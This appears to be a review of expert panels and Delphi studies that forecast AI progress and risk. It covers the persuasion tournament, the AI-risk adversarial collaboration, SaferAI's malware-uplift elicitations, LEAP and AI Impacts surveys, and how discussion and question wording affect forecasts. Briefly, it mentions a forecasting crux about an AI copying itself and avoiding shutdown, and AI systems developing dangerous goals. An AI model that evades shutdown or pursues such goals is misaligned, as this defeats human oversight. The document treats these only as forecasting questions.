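Most panels that have forecast AI progress or AI risks asked members for private estimates first, then had them discuss and revise. None of these panels had a comparison group that went straight into discussion, so their results can't show whether the first estimates improved the final ones. They do show that specialists often change their estimates very little after discussion, and that a large panel can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve.

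### Delphi studies of AI

People have asked groups to forecast machine intelligence for as long as the field has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s. RAND's 1964 Delphi study had a panel on automation, and a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues covers 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI.

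Such forecasts are hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The RAND report, which language models drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Some Delphi studies don't collect first estimates at all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 15 experts to write down which questions about AI forecasting researchers should work on, then sent them a summary for comment. Only after that did 12 of the experts score each question from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They scored the questions once, having already seen what the others thought, so nobody can tell how the group's views affected the scores. (One of the topics they ranked highest was how to validate forecasts.)

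A much larger Delphi, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did collect first ratings. In September 2025, experts used a five-point scale to rate items such as how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks. In October and November, they saw anonymous comments and histograms of everyone's ratings, and could revise their answers. To save them time, the organisers pre-filled each expert's form with their earlier answers.

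That is a sensible courtesy to 272 busy people, but it makes keeping an old answer the easiest choice. If someone's rating stays the same for three rounds, a reader can't tell whether the others' arguments failed to persuade them or they just didn't reconsider it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of long discussion on AI questions took place in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. The tournament had four stages, starting with private forecasts and then moving to team discussion.

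The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward discourages arguments that are persuasive but misleading. But it is difficult to apply to a question about the year 2100, because nobody will know which reasons helped until long after the tournament.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months of discussion. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't face an embarrassing score for decades. It would be puzzling, they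 say, if participants had weighed the evidence impartially.

Two of their findings fit this explanation. People who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

However, the lack of movement has a more charitable explanation. The main arguments about AI risk were already public in 2022, and many of the specialists had presumably spent years on them, so hearing them again would have given those specialists no reason to change their forecasts. The tournament's results fit both explanations, because forecasts would stay the same under either one.

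The finding about long and short ranges is mildly encouraging for a panel on a nearer milestone, such as test X, because members who expect to see the answer within a few years have more reason to give up a bad estimate. The overestimates also suggest that revealing first estimates is useful even if nobody revises, because members at least learn what their colleagues think.

An organiser would most like to know whether the forecasts became more accurate from one stage to the next. That comparison is possible in principle because everyone forecast privately at the start, but the institute's summary of the questions resolved so far compares only types of forecaster and ways of combining forecasts.

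Even a clear improvement between stages would be hard to interpret, because participants also had four months to read the news. Opinions about AI can move quickly without any group discussion. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large survey of experts was 13 years earlier when the survey was repeated a year later. To separate the effects of discussion and news, the organisers would have needed some participants to update their forecasts over the same four months without discussing them.

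### The AI questions that have resolved

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

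| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

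Both groups erred in the same direction on all four questions, so averaging their forecasts could do little to help. Perhaps the first forecasts were even lower and discussion improved them, but the summary doesn't compare first and final forecasts.

The four misses are also weaker evidence than four independent misses, because faster-than-expected progress in language models could explain all of them.

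These forecasts record what people expected in 2022. The leading models now score close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU, so researchers can learn little about those models from either benchmark. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A panel forecasting a benchmark score therefore has to consider that progress may make the question obsolete before the deadline.

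The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology, so the AI result is not a reason for a panel to always defer to specialists. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

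In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than generalists did. They were more accurate than generalists where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Their better results on AI may reflect knowledge of the field or just optimism about a technology they work on. Across all the tournament's short-run questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

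Combining forecasts made a much bigger difference to accuracy than choosing between types of forecaster. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Forecasts can be combined this way without any discussion, so the gain is not evidence that the later stages of the tournament improved accuracy.

Even the median did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked for the AI benchmarks. It is still a reason to calculate the trend before a panel meets, then score the panel against both the trend and the average of the first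 estimates.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Good short-run forecasters did not tend to share a particular view of the long run, so the results so far are little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

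The tournament's organisers wondered why the two sides had not converged, so in April and May 2023 they ran a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it in a summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The question was the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is a risk rather than a milestone, and the panel won't be able to check the answer soon.

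The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and in video calls. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned group.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
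| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

How much the two sides converged depends on the measure. The gap between their medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of that came from the concerned side. In relative terms, both sides moved equally far, since the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned side's fell by a fifth. The higher median was 250 times the lower one at the start and still 167 times at the end.

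Not all of this small movement came from discussion. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. The organisers had also selected people who strongly disagreed, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time, even without discussion. A group that forecast twice without talking would have shown how much the forecasts would have moved anyway.

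The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. The organisers found moderate evidence against this, because participants put in many hours and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants had therefore heard and understood each other's reasons during the discussion, but didn't find them convincing enough to change their forecasts.

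The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points), so short-term expectations explained little of the disagreement.

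Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The two sides differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in all relevant areas, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, they gave much closer answers, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants.

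The final explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

The two sides nearly agreed on one milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They were far apart on a later stage, when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The failure to converge on catastrophe therefore doesn't mean a panel will fail to converge on every AI question. A panel on test X would forecast a more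 clearly defined event, with fewer steps between the evidence and the answer.

Averaging the two groups' final medians would have been misleading, because the mean is about 10%, a figure that neither group's typical member would have defended. An organiser with results like these should publish both groups' estimates and the reasons for the gap. Everyone made a first forecast, so the project can't show whether committing to a number made people more stubborn. The participants were chosen for their firm opinions, so leaving out the written forecast might not have made much difference.

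### Two groups with the same information

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small panel that is the most useful for seeing how individual specialists revise their estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop and published each expert's first and second estimates.

The experts estimated a criminal group's chance of successfully creating malware for an attack on a large company if it had a language model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers told the experts that the chance of success without a language model was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study.

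The experts worked in two groups. For each of five tasks, they had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and enter a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes to look at the others' estimates and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise. The published estimates cover seven experts on the first two tasks and five on the rest. The table gives the group means calculated from these estimates.

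| Hardest task the model can solve, by fastest human time | Group A, first → second | Group B, first → second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% → 28.3% | 41.8% → 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% → 41.5% | 27.4% → 27.7% |
| 123 minutes | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% |
| 244 minutes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% |
| 330 minutes | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% |

Ten of the 29 pairs of estimates did not change, and the median change was one percentage point. Within each group, the range of estimates narrowed on every task where members had disagreed.

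The two groups did not move closer together on the hardest tasks. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve difficult technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than solving isolated puzzles, so the model would add little. On the 244-minute task, discussion widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25, mainly because one member of group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, closer to that group's other two members.

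The organisers would have reported a chance of about 72% for the hardest task if they had run only group A, and 38% if they had run only group B. The experts agreed closely within group A and even more closely within group B. Discussion made groups' estimates diverge in Navajas and colleagues' TEDx experiment, and it may have done the same here, but the organisers didn't assign experts to groups at random, so the members may have differed from the start. Either way, agreement within one small group was a poor guide to what another group of specialists would conclude.

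The large drop in group B's first row came from one person, who wrote 75% and then changed it to 30%. This reduced the mean of all seven experts' estimates from 35% to 28%. The median was 28% both before and after discussion, so taking the median of the first estimates would have dealt with this outlier without any discussion. Discussion was more useful for showing how people read the question. Some asked whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, how well the company defended itself and how much time the criminals had. After the workshop, the organisers removed answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question.

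First estimates on the later tasks were not fully independent either, because the experts had already heard each other's views on the earlier tasks. One member of group B wrote next to the estimate for the final task that, "from discussion", whether the puzzle resembled a real network mattered more than whether it was hard. If that note was submitted with the first estimate, as the procedure required, earlier discussion had influenced the estimate before the group discussed that task. Organisers can avoid this by collecting first estimates for all the questions before any discussion begins.

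Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The 25% starting figure may have influenced them too. No expert went below it, which makes sense if a language model can only help, but group B's lowest answers were within a percentage point of it. Measuring the figure's influence would have required giving other experts a different one.

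We can't know which group was closer to the truth, because nobody can observe how often criminals would succeed with a hypothetical model. Both groups also wrote estimates before talking, so the workshop doesn't show what would have happened without those estimates.

### A longer study of ransomware

The same organisation, SaferAI, then ran a longer study with nine experts on ransomware attacks against a smaller company, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The experts made their first estimates in their own time, discussed these in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then gave second estimates alone. This avoided the pilot's problem of earlier discussions affecting later first estimates.

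The organisers also clarified the question, settling one of the points that had confused experts in the pilot. According to Murray and colleagues, a model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

Asking about a given level of ability suits a field that changes so quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, solved more than half. An estimate of what criminals could do with a model at a certain level still applies when a new model reaches that level. But a panel on test X would still have to estimate separately when a model will reach it.

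The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. When Lorenz and Fritz compared human panels with panels of language models, the gaps were also largest on open-ended counts and long-range forecasts. In the experiments with pairs, discussion helped most on open-ended questions like these.

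The study also examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the interval with the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave wider intervals when they were far from the group's mean, but others hardly did.

A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault. If four specialists overlook that test X is about to become harder, the fifth has good reason to give a late date with a narrow interval. The researchers acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value, so the correlation measures attention to the group rather than calibration.

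First estimates can also reveal careless answers. One expert apparently ignored the figure for attacks without AI and gave a value a third of that size, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. A facilitator who checks the first estimates before the workshop can ask about such answers, which might otherwise distort the average unnoticed.

All nine experts estimated before talking. For the human results, the researchers report the spread of the estimates but not how much they changed between rounds, so their results don't show what the workshop contributed. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because both the method and the field are so new.

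Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would simply accept the organisers' numbers. For three of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity reviewer had to check, they secretly replaced the estimate and its explanation with false ones. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence against anchoring, but the test involved only one person, whose job was to look for mistakes. A panel member who sees a plausible starting figure and has 49 more estimates to make may not examine it so closely.

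## Do the laboratory findings carry over to AI milestones?

The laboratory findings carry over only in part. Discussing reasons seems to matter more for AI milestones than for general-knowledge questions, and exchanging numbers alone seems to matter less, because forecasters can all err in the same direction and may not have the same event in mind. Nobody has tested whether writing an estimate first helps with AI questions, but nothing about these questions makes it a worse idea.

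### A panel that answers in private

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the first three surveys drew 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month, participants answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning, and they can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

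LEAP members answer individually and can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results. The procedure has no discussion or revision round. Researchers can therefore use LEAP to get many averages of individual forecasts as benchmarks, but not to find out what sharing the estimates would add.

The panel does show how much forecasts can change without organised discussion. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 26% of those who answered both times had moved by more than one level, 15% up and 11% down. Some movement of this kind is likely when a panel waits months between its first and final estimates, whether or not its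 members talk.

Over the same period, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The superforecasters may have raised their forecasts because of the news or because they read the experts' published answers. LEAP didn't withhold the results from any members for comparison, so we can't tell which.

### Dates without an upper limit

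In the experiments with pairs, discussion helped most on questions without an upper limit, and milestone dates have none either. But someone guessing Hamburg's population can rule out 15 million by comparing it with Berlin's, while forecasters of advanced AI have no similar way to rule out a very late date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human job better and more cheaply by 2116. That may be far too late, but a colleague who thinks so can only offer arguments. Discussion is therefore more likely to remove extreme errors on a near milestone with a measurable trend, such as test X, than on a distant and general one.

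Some members may also think the milestone will never happen, and an organiser can't average "never" with 2035. LEAP deals with this by asking separately whether and when there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

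A reader could easily take 2050 as the year when AGI becomes as likely as not, but the 80% has to come in too. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens around 2057. (This is rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different experts.)

### When every estimate is too late

Suppose the five specialists' dates for test X are 2031, 2033, 2035, 2040 and 2051, and a system first passes in 2029. The mean is 2038, nine years late. Three of the five dates are on the same side of the mean as the true date, so φ is 0.6, and a discussion that one member dominates is more likely than not to move the group in the right direction.

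It can't move the group all the way, however. If the weights are not negative and add up to 1, any weighted average of the five dates satisfies

2031 ≤ Σ *wᵢxᵢ* ≤ 2051

The most accurate panel member, a specialist, wrote 2031, so the panel's forecast would be two years late even if everyone deferred to that specialist. The panel can reach the correct year, 2029, only if somebody offers a reason that would also change the specialist's mind.

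AI forecasts have shown signs of shared error. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated the benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament, and LEAP's experts did the same with the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A panel can therefore share a large error even when scores are capped at 100%.

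The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader noted in a comment below the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two, so it was off by about three problems.

The median also obscures the forecasts of members who expected faster progress. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, so weighting the forecasts differently might have made the group forecast more accurate. A researcher needs the individual first estimates to check whether any panel member's initial forecast was accurate.

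Recruiting from several fields may not solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, although individuals disagreed a great deal. An organiser also can't correct for past misses by moving every date earlier. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2023 survey.

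The laboratory evidence in favour of sharing reasons therefore becomes more relevant, since doing so can move a group's forecast outside the range of its first estimates. The findings about who should have the most influence only help a group choose a better point within that range, so they become less useful.

### Estimates that go out of date

The best AI system may change between two rounds of a panel, unlike the diameter of Jupiter, which stays fixed while students discuss it. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, members forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours.

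On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by December had already happened. The panel's median may also combine forecasts from people who had seen this result with forecasts made before it was published.

It is unclear whether 3.4 hours was too low. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists 8 May as the last logged update. Progress may have continued after that date, because METR may measure models some time after their release and may skip some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

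The measurements are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 170 minutes. A gap of 18 minutes between a forecast and a result is small by comparison. A new set of tasks can also change the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced one, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecast that was correct under the old tasks could therefore look wrong under the new ones.

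Measured on the new tasks, horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they grow by 38% in two months, which was the gap between questionnaires in RAND's 1964 Delphi study. If a panel's second estimates were 38% higher than its first, its members might have kept up with the trend without learning anything from one another.

Forecasters who follow the field closely also revise quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits its author's forecast from a month earlier that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast was already a little above the long-run trend, but the author now thought it had been too cautious. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028 after about three months. His reasons included new models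 and METR's new set of tasks. An AI system counts as an automated coder when its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

Fast progress makes it more harmful for members to cling to their first estimates, since news such as a surprising test result should move all their estimates in the same direction. It also gives less reason to trust members who don't revise. In the laboratory, people who kept their estimates were often more accurate, perhaps because they knew something about the answer. A specialist who keeps an April estimate in June may know something, or may not have read about the models released in May. LEAP plans to examine whether members who forecast the short run well share particular views about the long run, but nobody seems to have tested whether more accurate AI forecasters revise less after seeing colleagues' estimates.

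An organiser can avoid much of this by fitting the first estimates, the discussion and the revisions into a day or two. If that isn't possible, a few members who revise without contact with the others can serve as a control group.

### Numbers in the question

The AI Impacts surveys provide the clearest evidence that wording affects AI forecasts. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of two versions of its timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

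For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away in the fixed-years version. The two should give the same result, since both elicit points on the same curve. Counting from 2023, researchers from the same population gave a date of either 2040 or 2057, depending on the version they received. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the previous year's survey.

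The numbers on the form may have acted as anchors, since seeing "50 years" could make a distant date feel reasonable. The survey shows that the version of the form affects the answers, but not why. Whatever the cause, writing estimates privately does not prevent the effect, because everyone reads the form alone before answering.

LEAP gave its members a questionable number too. It asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, and showed them a baseline of 2% from an early version of a research paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the baseline they saw but only about four times the revised one. It's unknown whether members would have forecast a higher share if they had seen 4.1%, because LEAP showed all of them the same baseline.

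These cases strengthen the laboratory findings on anchors from the organiser. A panel can copy AI Impacts and give each version of a question to half its members. The gap between the two groups' forecasts would show how much the forecast depends on the form of the question, though the average of the two may still be wrong.

### Different definitions of AGI

Two specialists whose AGI forecasts differ by decades may disagree only about what "AGI" means. In an extreme case, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave 2047 as the 50% date for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

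Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and a request to name a job that machines would take over last. Picturing that last job may have made full automation seem further away.

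AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. A panel could use this kind of calculation to decide which of two conflicting answers needs more explanation.

Even specialists in AI forecasting can mix up the definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that the forecast for all occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

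Other forecasts use still other definitions of the milestone. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest AI Impacts survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives the blogger's own dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from a Romanian technology site, describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers.

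| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| LEAP | Outperform a top-tenth professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
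| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years away |

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists. A LEAP member could agree with them about what today's systems can do and still forecast AGI for 2050, because LEAP's definition requires much more.

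Definitions don't explain all the differences. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than AI Impacts' "every task", yet LEAP's central date is eight years later. The two surveys asked different people at different times, and LEAP also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains even among people who use the same definition and see the same data.

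Narrower milestones have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. If two panel members forecast "task length" without settling the success rate, their estimates could differ by a factor of ten even if they agree completely about the model.

Averaging such estimates doesn't answer either question. Averaging assumes that everyone is estimating the same true value. Laboratory experimenters guarantee this by asking about Jupiter or the Eiffel Tower, but the organiser of an AI panel has to make sure of it. IDEA's practice of clarifying the question before members estimate is therefore more valuable here than the trivia experiments could show, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal a forecast.

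### A dispute over a scenario question

In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

A writer who posts as titotal objected in December 2025, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, that a forecast of votes isn't a probability. Take a member who thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%, although her own probability is 25%. (These figures are invented.)

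One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. If so, the 23% figure mixes predictions of votes with probabilities, and nobody can separate the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its paper and launch announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself on the grounds that, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. The institute also argued that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings, and titotal accepts that one flawed question doesn't undermine the rest.

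Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, has a separate complaint about anchoring. The "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which Bouchard considers very ambitious for 2030. A member who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, but the label may have made these advances seem like a minimum.

titotal recommends asking members directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding separate questions that the institute can score. A short discussion before anyone answered might also have exposed the problem, since it takes only one member to ask whether 23% means a chance or a share of the votes.
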